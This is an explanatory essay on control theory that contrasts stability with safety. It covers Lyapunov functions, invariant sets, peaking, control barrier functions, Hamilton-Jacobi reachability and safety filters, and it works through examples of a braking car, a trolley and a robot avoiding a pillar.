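# Keeping systems out of unsafe states: reachability analysis, control barrier functions and what they imply for AI safety

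## Stability and safety as two different guarantees

Control theory is the engineering mathematics of making a system behave as intended by acting on it while it runs. Its applications range from classic devices such as thermostats and steam-engine governors to recent ones such as autopilots and self-driving cars. A controller's designer may want to guarantee both stability and safety, and a controller can provide either without the other. Stability means that the system will settle at a chosen operating point and return to it after a disturbance. Safety, in the technical sense, means that the system will never enter certain states, such as a collision.

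### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, in metres, its closing speed is v, in metres per second, and its maximum braking deceleration is a, in metres per second squared. The pair (d, v) is the car's state. Lecture notes from Purdue University define the state as the information at one moment that, together with the inputs, determines what the system does next. Once we know d and v, knowing which street the car came from doesn't help us predict its motion.

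The input is what the controller chooses at each moment, here a braking rate u anywhere between 0 and a. A disturbance is an influence that the controller does not choose, for instance a slope that pushes the car forward at a rate w. Until the car stops, its motion follows two short equations, in which the prime stands for a rate of change:

d′ = −v and v′ = w − u.

Feedback means the controller repeatedly measures the state and recomputes the input from it. A timer that applies the brakes three seconds after the start, whatever the car is doing, is control without feedback.

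### Returning to a set point

Suppose the car has no wall ahead and its controller can use the throttle as well as the brakes. The textbook chapter *Stability* uses the example of a car under cruise control at 50 mph. If something disturbs the speed, one expects it to return to 50 mph. Formally, a set point is stable if, for any tolerance ε, however small, there is a starting distance δ such that every path that begins within δ of the set point stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, the paths that start nearby converge to it over time. From here on, "stability" on its own means asymptotic stability.

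The definition is local and guarantees nothing for starting states outside the "region of attraction". Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a summary for students, uses that term for the set of all starting states from which the system converges.

Engineers usually prove stability by finding a Lyapunov function rather than by solving the equations of motion. A Lyapunov function is a quantity V that is zero at the set point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path. The idea is modeled on energy, which a pendulum with friction keeps losing until it hangs still. For the cruise control, suppose that the set speed is v* and that the controller accelerates the car at the rate k(v* − v), where v is the car's speed and k is a positive constant. Then V = (v − v*)² is a Lyapunov function, because its rate of change is −2k(v − v*)², which is negative whenever v differs from v*. The error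 therefore shrinks, and we can prove this without computing any trajectories.

This cruise control will hold 20 m/s very well, all the way into the wall. The distance d appears nowhere in V.

### Staying out of a forbidden set

To say anything about the wall one has to name the states that the car must never enter. These form the forbidden set, here every state with d below zero, where the front of the car has reached the place that the wall occupies. (A car that stops just touching the wall has d = 0 and counts as safe.)

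Safety requires an invariant set, meaning a set that the system never leaves once it is inside. Being outside the forbidden set is not enough, because a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s is still outside that set but will soon enter it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of methods for enforcing safety, defines a system under a given controller as safe with respect to a set if every path that starts in the set stays there. If the controller has not been chosen yet, one must ask whether some controller can make the set invariant.

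For the car, we can find such a set with school mechanics. Braking at the full rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres. The spare distance, h = d − v²/(2a), is what would be left in front of the car after a full stop. On a flat road with the brakes fully on, d and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant until the car is at rest. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant set under full braking, and none of them lies in the wall.

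A Lyapunov function also produces invariant sets. Since V can only fall, a system that starts with V below some level stays below it. If all the states below that level avoid the forbidden set, the stability proof also proves safety. Ames and colleagues point out that every smaller level set becomes invariant as well, so the system can never move to a higher value of V, even temporarily. Safety alone is far less restrictive. A driver who only wants to miss the wall can speed up, slow down and change her mind as long as h does not go negative.

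### Something bad never happens, something good eventually does

Computer science makes a precise version of this distinction for programs that run several processes at once, which have too many possible orders of execution to test them all. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what must be proved about such a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The program never stops with a wrong answer" is a safety property, and "the program stops" is a liveness property. A program that runs forever without answering satisfies the first but not the second.

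Lamport's worked example is a buffer that holds at most b messages. One process adds messages and another removes them, and the safety property is that neither process writes to a full buffer or reads from an empty one. He attaches a condition to each point in the program and calls a state legitimate when the conditions that apply there hold. He then shows that the program starts in a legitimate state and that every step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. The legitimate states therefore form an invariant set, which he found using logic, whereas the car example required mechanics.

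Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the two notions exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. Take a run σ that violates a property P. If P is a safety property, there must be some moment i by which the damage is done. Writing σᵢ for the run up to that moment, and β for any continuation whatever:

σ ∉ P implies that, for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.

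So a violation of safety shows up at a definite moment, and no later behaviour repairs it. For a liveness property the opposite holds. Every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β such that αβ is in P, so it is never too late, and no finite stretch of observation can prove a violation. (A footnote in the paper cites Cicero on life and hope.)

Safety and liveness therefore require different kinds of proof. Alpern and Schneider note that safety rests on an invariance argument and liveness on a well-foundedness argument, which in practice means finding a measure that decreases as the program runs and cannot decrease forever. This measure clearly resembles a Lyapunov function. Ames and colleagues apply the same distinction to control, with invariance as an example of safety and asymptotic stability as an example of liveness. In these terms, they argue, control theory has given safety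 much less attention than liveness.

The match between stability and liveness is a little loose. Asymptotic stability requires convergence, which is a liveness property, but it also requires the system to stay within ε of the set point, which is a safety property by the 1985 definition. This mix is to be expected, because Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part of stability guarantees only that a system starting close enough to the set point stays in a neighbourhood of it, and the definition does not relate that neighbourhood to the position of the wall.

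### Forbidden, irreversible and bound to fail

Three descriptions of a bad state are easy to run together, and the car can satisfy them in different combinations.

A forbidden state is one that the designer has chosen to rule out, and that choice need not reflect how much harm the state causes. If the rule is "never touch the wall", a collision that scratches the bumper violates it just as a fatal crash does.

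An irreversible state is one from which no later input leads back to acceptable states. A fatal crash is irreversible. A scratch is reversible if a workshop's repairs count as inputs, but not if only braking and steering do. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017) includes this distinction in its model of a self-driving car. The controller can completely undo a near-collision while driving, but after a collision, full restoration, if it is possible at all, has to take place off-line, with the vehicle out of service. Every safety violation is what computer scientists call irremediable, meaning that nothing done later can change the fact that it happened, but only some violations leave the system in an irreversible state. Mending a bumper, for example, returns the car to an acceptable state, although the statement "this car never touched the wall" remains false.

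A state of inevitable failure lies outside the forbidden set, but no permitted input can keep the system from entering that set under the worst disturbance allowed for. The car is in such a state when it is 30 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s and able to brake at 5 m/s². It is still undamaged, but it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. Even with full braking from that moment, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

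Roboticists call such states inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states* defines one as a state from which the robot eventually collides whatever trajectory it follows, given the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies the same idea to aircraft. A state belongs to the set if every flyable path from it, continued indefinitely, eventually passes through a forbidden state.

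Momentum makes states from which a collision is inevitable common. In *The region of inevitable collision* (2020), LaValle observes that for driftless systems, which stay put when no control is applied, this region coincides with the obstacles themselves. For systems with momentum, the two are nearly the same at low speeds, but the region grows with the square of the speed, because stopping distance does. He also distinguishes being trapped from being bound to collide. A car that cannot reverse is trapped once it drives into a dead-end alley, but it can stop there unharmed.

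An unavoidable failure can still be minor. A car with the same brakes, travelling at 3.3 m/s and 1 m from the wall, is certain to hit it, but it does so at just under 1 m/s and is only scratched.

### What one has to know

The 1985 definition of safety lets the continuation β be any sequence of states, including sequences that no real car could follow. By that definition, the car at 30 m has not yet violated safety, because it could be standing still in the next instant. A crash is unavoidable only if we restrict the continuations to those the brakes and tyres allow, which requires facts about the brakes and tyres. The road may matter too. If it may slope down towards the wall and push the car forward at up to 1 m/s², the worst-case net braking is 4 m/s² and the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 50 m. A car travelling at that speed 45 m from the wall can therefore stop in time on a flat road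 but not on the steepest such slope.

Assessing a vehicle's safety requires more information when there is other traffic. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) looks for the moment in recorded driving at which a collision became unavoidable. At each step, it computes whether the vehicle under study still had an evasive path within the limits of tyre friction. The calculation takes the near-future paths of all surrounding vehicles as given, because they are in the recording. A controller on the road must rely on forecasts or bounds for those paths.

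The Lyapunov argument for the cruise control, by contrast, held for any positive k, and in practice such a controller corrects for a headwind in the same way as a hill, without having to distinguish them. This suggests that guaranteeing safety requires a kind of knowledge that guaranteeing stability does not.

There is some evidence against treating that as settled. In Lamport's buffer, liveness needs the stronger assumption. His safety proof holds even if the computer runs one process forever and starves the other, while a liveness proof has to assume that this does not happen. The likely explanation is that a program can stay safe by doing nothing, while a car travelling at 20 m/s cannot. A designer can also choose a weaker safety guarantee. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* acknowledges that nobody can in general guarantee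 the absence of all collisions in an unknown environment. It instead guarantees what it calls passive motion safety, which means that if a collision does take place, the robot will be at rest. This narrows the forbidden set to collisions while the robot is moving, without requiring the robot to know more about its environment.

Does a safety guarantee require knowledge that a stability guarantee does not, and if so, how much and what kind? A dispute about advanced AI raises much the same question, whether people can steer a system they do not understand by watching and correcting it, or whether they need a predictive model to avoid catastrophe.

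## Why a stable system can still enter a forbidden state

The car under cruise control hit the wall because its controller did not account for distance. A controller can also break a limit on the quantity it regulates, even when the system is stable.

### Overshoot

A motorized trolley stands on a rail and has to stop at a mark 10 m away. People work on the stretch of rail that begins 4 m beyond the mark, so the trolley must never go there. Let x be its position relative to the mark, in metres. Then x = −10 at the start, and the forbidden set is every state with x > 4. The controller pulls the trolley towards the mark as a spring would and also resists its motion:

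x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = 0.

The double prime stands for acceleration. The number ω sets how quickly the trolley responds, and the damping ratio ζ sets how quickly its oscillations die out. If both are positive, the mark is asymptotically stable and the trolley converges to it from every start. But if ζ is below 1, a trolley released from rest overshoots, meaning it runs past the mark before coming back.

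Its size follows from solving the equation. For a trolley released from rest at a distance D short of the mark, the velocity is

x′ = D(ω²/β) exp(−ζωt) sin(βt), where β = ω√(1 − ζ²).

The sine next reaches zero at t = π/β, so that is when the trolley turns round. Putting this time into the solution for x gives the turning point:

x = D exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)).

With ζ = 0.2, the exponent is −0.64 and the exponential is 0.53, so the trolley overshoots the mark by 53 per cent of the distance it had to cover. That is 5.3 m, which takes it 1.3 m into the forbidden stretch. It then swings back to 2.8 m short of the mark, overshoots again by 1.5 m, and eventually settles at the mark.

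The overshoot does not depend on ω, so a slower controller with the same damping ratio overshoots just as far. Raising ζ to 0.28 cuts the overshoot to 40 per cent, which is just enough to keep the trolley out of the forbidden stretch from this start, but not from 15 m away. Safety depends on where the trolley starts, even though the controller is stable from every start. Even at ζ = 0.2, a trolley that starts 7 m from the mark overshoots by only 3.7 m and stays out of the forbidden stretch.

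### Peaking

A damping ratio of 1 removes this kind of overshoot altogether. Suppose that the designer can set the trolley's acceleration u directly, so that x″ = u, and chooses u = −k²x − 2kx′. This is the same equation as before, with ζ = 1 and ω = k. From x = 1 at rest, the position is

x = (1 + kt) exp(−kt),

which is always positive, so the trolley never passes the mark. Its speed is k²t exp(−kt). That is greatest at t = 1/k, where it equals k/e, with e the constant 2.718. For k = 10 the peak is 3.7 m/s, and for k = 100 it is 37 m/s.

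By the usual measure, the second setting, k = 100, is much better because it brings the trolley within a centimetre of the mark in 0.07 seconds instead of 0.7. But if the rail has a speed limit of 5 m/s, the trolley stays below it with k = 10 and reaches about seven times the limit with k = 100, because covering most of a metre in a time of about 1/k requires a speed proportional to k. A designer who wants to keep the speed low can choose u = −x − 10.1x′ instead. The trolley then never exceeds 0.1 m/s from the same start, but takes about 46 seconds to come within a centimetre of the mark.

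Control theorists call this effect peaking. In *Peaking and stabilization*, Sussmann and Kokotovic (1989) observed that feedback can make a controllable linear system (one whose inputs can steer it to any state) converge as fast as the designer likes, but its trajectories generally "go far away before they go to zero". *Estimates of Amplitudes of Transient Regimes in Quasi-Controllable Discrete Systems* (2009) warns that such peaks can make a stable system fail completely, and that they get worse when the designer tries to make the system as stable as possible.

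How bad the peaks must get depends on n, the number of quantities in the state. For the trolley n is 2, because its state consists of position and speed. Polyak and Smirnov, in *Large deviations in continuous-time linear single-input control systems*, credit the general bound to work that Izmailov published in 1987. If the feedback makes every component of the motion decay at a rate of at least σ, then some start at distance 1 from the set point leads, within a time 1/σ, to a distance of at least

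γσⁿ⁻¹.

The constant γ depends on the system but not on the feedback, so no choice of feedback removes the effect. For the trolley, converging ten times faster makes the peak about ten times higher. With three quantities in the state, the same speedup makes the peak a hundred times higher.

Very slow feedback has a matching problem, which Polyak and Smirnov also analyse. If the trolley with k = 0.1 passes the mark at 1 m/s, the controller brakes so gently that the trolley runs on for 3.7 m before it turns back. For this system, k = 1 is a good compromise, because the sum x² + x′² never increases and so the state never gets further from the set point than it was at the start. Longer chains of the same kind are harder to keep near the set point. For a chain of ten quantities, each the rate of change of the one before, Polyak and Smirnov set all ten decay rates equal and looked for the best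 common value. Even with the best value they found, a start with every quantity equal to 1 led to a peak of about 97. They found numerically that unequal rates can lower the peak, but they leave open how much of the deviation is unavoidable.

Peaking can also cost a system its convergence. Sussmann and Kokotovic (1991), in *The peaking phenomenon and the global stabilization of nonlinear systems*, studied cascades, in which a linear system feeds its state into a nonlinear one that would converge by itself. Lobry and Sari (2008), in *The peaking phenomenon and singular perturbations*, work through an example from that paper. In the trolley's terms, a further quantity z obeys

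z′ = −(1 + x′)z³/2.

When the trolley is at rest, z shrinks towards zero. When the trolley is moving back towards the mark faster than 1 m/s, the bracket is negative and z grows. Solving for z gives

1/z² = 1/z₀² + t + x − x₀,

where the subscript marks the values at the start. Let x₀ = 1 and z₀ = 2. With k = 1 the right-hand side stays positive and z decays to zero. With k = 100, x collapses so quickly that the right-hand side reaches zero after about a hundredth of a second, and z becomes infinite. The set point is still asymptotically stable, but this start lies outside its region of attraction. The faster controller has made that region smaller in the direction that matters here.

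The main positive result of the 1991 paper is that peaking does less damage if the nonlinear terms grow slowly enough. Lobry and Sari illustrate this by replacing z³/2 with z in the example, after which the system converges from every starting point for every k. The growth condition preserves stability but does not keep z within a limit. With k = 100 and the same starting point for the trolley, z climbs to about two and a half times its initial value before decaying. If z must stay below twice its initial value, the system enters a forbidden state even though it converges.

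### Safe without settling

A system can also be safe without being stable. One example is a satellite whose height above the ground varies between 500 and 900 km, where the forbidden set is everything below 200 km because the atmosphere there would soon bring it down. In the idealized case, with no drag and no pull from the Moon, the satellite's energy and angular momentum stay constant, and together they fix the orbit's lowest and highest points. The satellite goes round about every 99 minutes, never dropping below 500 km and never settling at any point.

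The orbit isn't stable in the sense used here either. If a brief thruster burst lowers its lowest point by a kilometre, nothing brings the satellite back to its old orbit. The satellite is still safe, with 299 km to spare, but another 299 such bursts would use up that margin. A controller that returned the satellite to its old orbit after each burst would prevent this. So although stability doesn't imply safety, convergence can help keep a system safe when small disturbances keep arriving.

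### When stability does yield safety

A Lyapunov function V can prove safety as well as stability. V never rises along a path, so a system that starts in a sublevel set (the states where V is at or below some level) stays there. A sublevel set that contains the starting state and no forbidden states is therefore a certificate of safety.

For the trolley, the natural choice is its energy per unit of mass, counting the pull of the controller as a spring:

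V = x′²/2 + ω²x²/2.

The trolley's energy never increases, because its rate of change is −2ζωx′². The forbidden stretch begins at x = 4, and the trolley needs an energy of at least 8ω² to reach it, even if it arrives with no speed. A trolley released from rest at distance D starts with energy ω²D²/2, so the certificate covers every release from rest up to 4 m from the mark.

With ζ = 0.2, the trolley stays out of the forbidden stretch from any distance up to 7.6 m. The certificate misses nearly half of the safe distances because it uses only the fact that energy never rises, even though damping removes 72 per cent of the energy between release and the first turning point. It also treats the two sides of the mark alike, though being 5 m away is harmful only past the mark.

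A designer can look for a better Lyapunov function. Polyak and Smirnov give a numerical method that searches for a feedback and an ellipsoidal sublevel set together. The designer prescribes a rate of convergence, and the method looks for the roundest possible ellipsoid that contains every start within distance 1 of the set point. Paths cannot leave the ellipsoid, so its longest axis limits the height of any peak. For very fast convergence, that limit grows as σⁿ⁻¹, the same power as in Izmailov's lower bound. The method can thus find a feedback with peaks of the smallest possible order, but the ellipsoid still has to stretch, and a longer ellipsoid is more likely to reach into a forbidden set.

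Choosing V well doesn't remove the objection of Ames and colleagues that every smaller sublevel set also becomes invariant. Suppose the trolley is 2 m short of its mark and should back up to 3 m to let someone cross the rail. The move is safe, but it raises V, so a controller that must keep V from rising cannot make it.

The certificate also depends on knowing how the system behaves throughout the sublevel set, not only near the set point. Suppose that some quantity x obeys the equation

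x′ = −x + x³,

and that values above 2 are forbidden. Near zero the cubic term is tiny, and an engineer might reasonably leave it out. The simplified equation x′ = −x has the Lyapunov function V = x², which falls everywhere. The forbidden values have V above 4, while a start at x = 1.5 has V = 2.25, so the start appears safe. In the real system V falls only while x is between −1 and 1. From 1.5, x grows and passes 2 after 0.15 units of time.

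The engineer was still right that zero is asymptotically stable. An omission that does not affect a local proof of stability can invalidate a safety certificate, because the forbidden states may lie well outside the region where the simplified model holds. Control engineers can even stabilize some systems without knowing their equations, but a sublevel set of V is of little use as a safety certificate unless they know where V decreases.

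### When the two aims conflict

Sometimes a controller temporarily cannot satisfy both its stability and safety requirements. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, give the example of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but also keeps a minimum following distance. If the set speed is 30 m/s and the car in front is doing 20, no controller can hold the speed for long and still keep the distance. Their controller must keep the distance, and it approaches the set speed when possible. They contrast this with an earlier design that combined both requirements in one "control Lyapunov barrier function" and provided no control law when the requirements conflicted.

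A less obvious conflict arises even when the target is safe and every start has a safe route to it. Consider a robot that can move in any direction on a factory floor, with a round pillar and a target a few metres east of the pillar. Its controller is continuous, meaning that it gives nearly the same velocity at nearby positions, and each start leads to only one path. Can such a controller bring the robot safely to the target from everywhere on the floor?

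A continuous controller cannot bring a robot safely to an asymptotically stable target from every point around a pillar. Suppose robots are released at the same moment from every point on a circle around the pillar, and can pass through one another. Robots that start close together move in nearly the same way, so their positions always form an unbroken loop. If they all converge to the target, the whole loop eventually lies in a small patch around it, to one side of the pillar. But the loop cannot get there without breaking or passing through the pillar, just as a rubber band lying around a post cannot slide off sideways. So if every robot avoids the pillar, at least one never reaches the target.

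*Stabilization with guaranteed safety using control Lyapunov-barrier function*, a 2016 paper by Romdlony and Jayawardhana, set out to guarantee both stability and safety with a single function. Braun and Kellett raised this difficulty in a 2020 comment on the paper. If the state space contains a bounded obstacle, no continuous feedback can bring every safe starting state to the target, so no function can certify such a feedback. The same argument works in three dimensions, with a sphere around the obstacle instead of a circle. It doesn't apply to the trolley, because the trolley's forbidden states fill everything on one side of a line and no loop of permitted states can surround them.

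The robot may fail to reach the target from only a few starting points. If it heads for the target and turns aside as it nears the pillar, the typical failure occurs when it starts due west of the pillar, exactly in line with the pillar and the target. Nothing then pushes it sideways, so it stops in front of the pillar. A slight nudge would free it, though robots that start close to that line will lose time near the pillar. A designer can't always count on a nudge, because some unwanted resting points are stable, including some that controllers built from control barrier functions create.

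A discontinuous controller can get round the obstruction. It could send the robot past the north side of the pillar from anywhere on or north of the line, and past the south side from anywhere else. In theory this works from every start, but with a real sensor, a robot near the line may measure its position as north one moment and south the next, and the controller may keep reversing its choice while the robot drifts towards the pillar. A more robust controller has a memory, so it can pick a side and switch only if the other becomes better by a clear margin. Control theorists call a controller that combines continuous motion with such switches a hybrid controller, and *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) uses this approach to combine the two aims.

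A continuous controller without memory cannot guarantee that the robot will both avoid the pillar and reach its target. The designer can still keep the robot safe by accepting that it may stop in front of the pillar and never reach the target.

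## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and states of inevitable failure

A designer who puts safety first still has to find out from which states the system can stay safe. For the car and the wall, the stopping distance was enough to determine this. There is no such formula for an aircraft near a mountainside or a robot among moving people, so the designer needs a method that starts from the equations of motion and a description of the forbidden states.

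The largest safe set consists of all states from which some control policy can avoid the forbidden set forever, whatever the allowed disturbances do. Every state outside it is either forbidden or a state of inevitable failure. Control engineers call this complement the backward reachable tube, because they compute it backwards in time from the forbidden set. *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (Kirchner, Ball and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a tube, which covers a whole period, from a backward reachable set, which covers only its last moment. The difference matters because nothing in the equations of motion stops a car from driving through a wall. If a car enters the wall after two seconds and comes out behind it after five, a backward reachable set for the five-second mark would miss the failure.

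The idea has roots in two branches of mathematics. In the 1950s Rufus Isaacs founded the theory of differential games, in which two players with opposed aims steer the same system. In his best-known example, the homicidal chauffeur, the driver of a fast car that turns badly tries to run down a slower but more agile pedestrian. Isaacs looked for the barrier between the starting positions from which the driver can force a hit and those from which the pedestrian can escape. Later, Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory described the set of states from which a system can stay within given limits forever, called the viability kernel. Li (2021) points out in *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis* that this is the set that remains after removing the backward reachable tube for an unlimited period.

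### Removing states by hand

A simple example of the computation uses a car that drives toward a wall in whole squares. The car's state consists of the number of free squares between it and the wall (0 to 3) and its speed (0 to 3 squares per step). At each step, the controller keeps the speed the same or changes it by one, within those limits. The car then advances at its new speed and crashes if that speed exceeds the number of free squares.

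That gives sixteen states, and the car is undamaged in all of them. Repeated passes through these states yield the largest safe set. Each pass removes every state from which every action leads to a crash or to a state removed on an earlier pass.

At speed 2 with no free squares ahead, the car still moves one square when it brakes, so it crashes. At speed 3 with zero or one free square, it moves two squares when it brakes and also crashes. The first pass removes these three states. The second pass removes speed 3 with two free squares, because braking there uses up both squares and leaves the car at speed 2 with none, a state the first pass removed. The third pass removes nothing, so the procedure stops.

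| Speed | 0 squares free | 1 free | 2 free | 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | removed, pass 1 | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | removed, pass 1 | removed, pass 1 | removed, pass 2 | safe |

A controller that checked only one step ahead would have allowed the state removed on the second pass. It would have detected the problem one step later, when no action could prevent failure.

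The twelve remaining states are the largest safe set. A car in a state removed on pass k crashes within k steps. Each remaining state has at least one action that leads to another remaining state. A controller that always picks such an action never crashes, so the procedure also produces a safe policy. The procedure must end because there are only sixteen states and every pass before the last removes at least one.

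With disturbances, a state is removed if, for every action, some allowed disturbance leads to a crash or an already removed state. Suppose ice may cancel the braking on any step. A moving car might then never slow down, so the passes eventually remove every state except the four in which it is standing still. If the designer knows the car will meet ice at most once, more states remain, but the state must also include whether the car has met ice yet. The size of the largest safe set therefore depends heavily on which disturbances the designer is prepared to rule out.

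### From a list of states to an equation

A car has infinitely many states, so no method can check them one at a time. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe the usual solution as replacing a "game of kind", which the controller either wins or loses, with a "game of degree", in which it tries to stay as far from failure as possible. The outcome of the second game is a number, which makes it possible to use calculus.

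The designer chooses a margin function ℓ that is positive outside the forbidden set and zero or negative inside it. The usual choice is the distance to the forbidden set, counted as negative inside, so for the car ℓ is d. A path's score is the smallest value of ℓ along it. The controller acts to maximize this score, and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The safety value function V(x, t) is the score that results when both act optimally from state x at time t until some final time T. If V(x, t) is positive, the controller can keep the system out of the forbidden set until T.

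Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that one can find the tube by solving a partial differential equation, which is an equation that relates the rates of change of a function in several directions. In the form that later work mostly uses, it reads

min { ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), ℓ(x) − V } = 0,

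with V(x, T) = ℓ(x). Its name is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality.

The function f gives the velocity of the state, which depends on the input u and the disturbance w. The gradient ∇V contains the slope of V along each coordinate of the state, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes because the state is moving. The controller chooses u to maximize that rate, while the worst-case disturbance w minimizes it. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes because less time remains, which leaves fewer chances to fail. The sum of these terms is the total rate of change of V under the best control and the worst disturbance.

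The other part, ℓ(x) − V, is the present margin minus the worst margin on the path from now on. It can't be negative, because that path includes the present moment. The minimum of the two parts must be zero, so at least one of them is zero at every state. If the worst moment lies ahead, the first part is zero and V stays constant along the path. If the worst moment is now, the second part is zero and V equals the present margin. At the final time T, no future is left, so V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

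The second part also handles the car that drives through the wall. Without this part, V would record only where the car ends up. In the original version of the equation, taking a minimum with zero has the same effect. Kirchner and colleagues describe this as "freezing" a path once it has entered the target, so that it cannot leave.

V often has creases, where its slope is undefined. A robot heading straight for a pillar does equally well by dodging left or right, and V has a crease along that line. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker kind of solution, called a viscosity solution, which picks out the correct function despite the creases.

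In practice, a computer stores V at the points of a grid. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard procedure. It begins with V = ℓ everywhere and moves backwards in small time steps. At each grid point, it computes the best V that the controller can guarantee one step later, then keeps the smaller of that value and the present margin. This again crosses off states, but it records a number for each state instead of only whether the state is safe. If the values stop changing, V no longer depends on time, and the region where V is positive is the largest safe set.

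The game must also specify what information each player can use. As CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, explains, the disturbance can depend on the present state and the controller's current input, but not on future inputs. This can slightly enlarge the set of states that count as unsafe. It makes no difference for the braking car, because the effects of the brakes and the slope simply add up. It matters when the effect of the disturbance depends on the controller's input, or the reverse, because the disturbance can then be tailored to that input.

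### A correction about the boundary

Under the 2005 theorem, every state at the edge of the tube, where V is exactly zero, is unsafe. Hirsch and colleagues show that this is wrong unless, for any two effects the disturbance can produce, it can also produce every effect between them.

Their counterexample amounts to a boat that drifts north at a constant speed towards a rock the size of a single point. The boat can move sideways at any speed up to 1, and a current always pushes it left or right at exactly 1. The boat starts due south of the rock, where the value function is zero because a current that keeps changing direction can hold the boat arbitrarily close to the north-south line through the rock. But the boat can still miss the rock. Its pilot does nothing until the current has moved the boat a tiny distance off the line, and then steers away from the line at full speed, which is enough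 to cancel any push back. If the current could also push at any speed below 1, it could cancel every move the pilot made and keep the boat on the line until it hit the rock.

Hirsch and colleagues reasonably think practitioners don't need to worry about this, since no engineer would want to rely on missing a rock by an arbitrarily small distance. In the standard theory, touching the forbidden set also counts as failure, unlike in the earlier car example, but this doesn't move the boundary.

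### The braking car, with good brakes and bad ones

The car is simple enough to solve by hand. While it is closing on the wall, the answer is

V = d − v²/(2a),

the same spare distance that school mechanics gave, and when it is at rest V is just d. To check this, note that V rises by 1 for each extra metre of distance and falls by v/a for each extra metre per second of speed. On a flat road, where d′ = −v and v′ = −u, the rate of change of V is therefore −v + uv/a. The best the controller can do is u = a, which makes the rate exactly zero, as the first part of the equation demands. The second part, ℓ − V, equals v²/(2a), which is never negative. So the formula satisfies the equation.

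At 20 m/s, V reaches zero at 40 m if the brakes deliver 5 m/s², and at 50 m if they deliver 4 m/s². A designer who wrongly assumes the stronger brakes will compute a 10 m margin at 50 m, where the true margin is zero.

Suppose a controller uses the wrong function and starts to brake at 40 m. It hits the wall at 8.9 m/s. The error can be detected before the crash, because the computed V would stay at zero with good brakes but starts falling by 4 m per second with these. A tenth of a second after braking begins, V is already 0.4 m below zero. But the brakes are fully on, so the controller has no better input. The cruise control could correct for a hill after the fact, but here the measurement that reveals the error comes too late to prevent the crash.

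A fixed safety margin is a poor remedy because the error grows with the square of the speed. A 10 m margin would have been just enough at 20 m/s, but at 30 m/s the two stopping distances are 90 m and 112.5 m, so the margin would have to be 22.5 m. It is better to plan for the worst case, as with the uncertain slope earlier, by treating braking strength as a disturbance that can take any value between 4 and 5 m/s². This gives V = d − v²/8, but it makes a car with perfect brakes keep a longer distance than it needs.

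If a designer later learns that the brakes have weakened, they have to compute V again. Herbert and colleagues studied whether starting from the old V instead of from ℓ saves time. They proved that the result is never too optimistic. If the old V is too high everywhere, as it is when the brakes have weakened, the computation also converges to the exact answer. If the brakes have improved, the old V is too low, and the computation may stop early at an answer that is more cautious than necessary. In their examples, which included a ten-dimensional quadcopter model whose mass and disturbances changed, starting from the old V was 1.6 times faster than starting afresh and 6.2 times faster than an untuned version with a discount factor, a technique also used in safe reinforcement learning.

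### The safety filter

A value function can supervise any other controller, including one that nobody has proved safe. This arrangement, called a safety filter, has three parts. A monitor computes how close the system is to a state from which failure is inevitable. A fallback policy can keep the system safe starting from its current state. An intervention rule determines when the fallback policy takes over.

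*DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus et al., 2025) describes the simplest such filter. While V is positive, the filter leaves the ordinary controller's input unchanged. When V reaches zero, it applies the input that maximizes the worst-case rate of change of V. This keeps V from falling below zero, so the system stays out of the forbidden set, provided that the model is right.

Engineers call this filter least restrictive. As long as V is positive, no action can make failure unavoidable in the next instant, so intervening before V reaches zero would block harmless actions, and waiting longer than that would be too late to prevent failure. If a driver with good brakes is heading for the wall at 20 m/s, the filter therefore lets her keep her foot on the accelerator until she is 40 m away, then brakes as hard as it can.

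Real filters step in a little before V reaches zero. If the computer checks V ten times a second, a car coasting at 20 m/s loses 2 m of margin between checks. Li's version of the rule switches when V falls below a small positive number, to allow for numerical errors. Emergency braking at the last possible moment is also uncomfortable for passengers. The quadratic-programming filters used with control barrier functions can start correcting the action well before the boundary.

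The filter also doesn't account for where the robot is meant to go, so it may steer the robot away from an obstacle and into a dead end. A planner that doesn't model the filter will keep proposing plans that the filter overrides. Borquez and colleagues address this by putting the filter inside the planner. Their planner simulates many random variations of its current plan and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better. Ordinary versions of this method waste much of the computation on paths that crash. Theirs filters every simulated path as it unfolds, so all of the paths are safe and help improve the plan. The planner still needs a second filter at the end, because averaging safe plans can produce an unsafe one. For example, averaging plans that pass an obstacle on the left with plans that pass it on the right can produce a plan that hits it.

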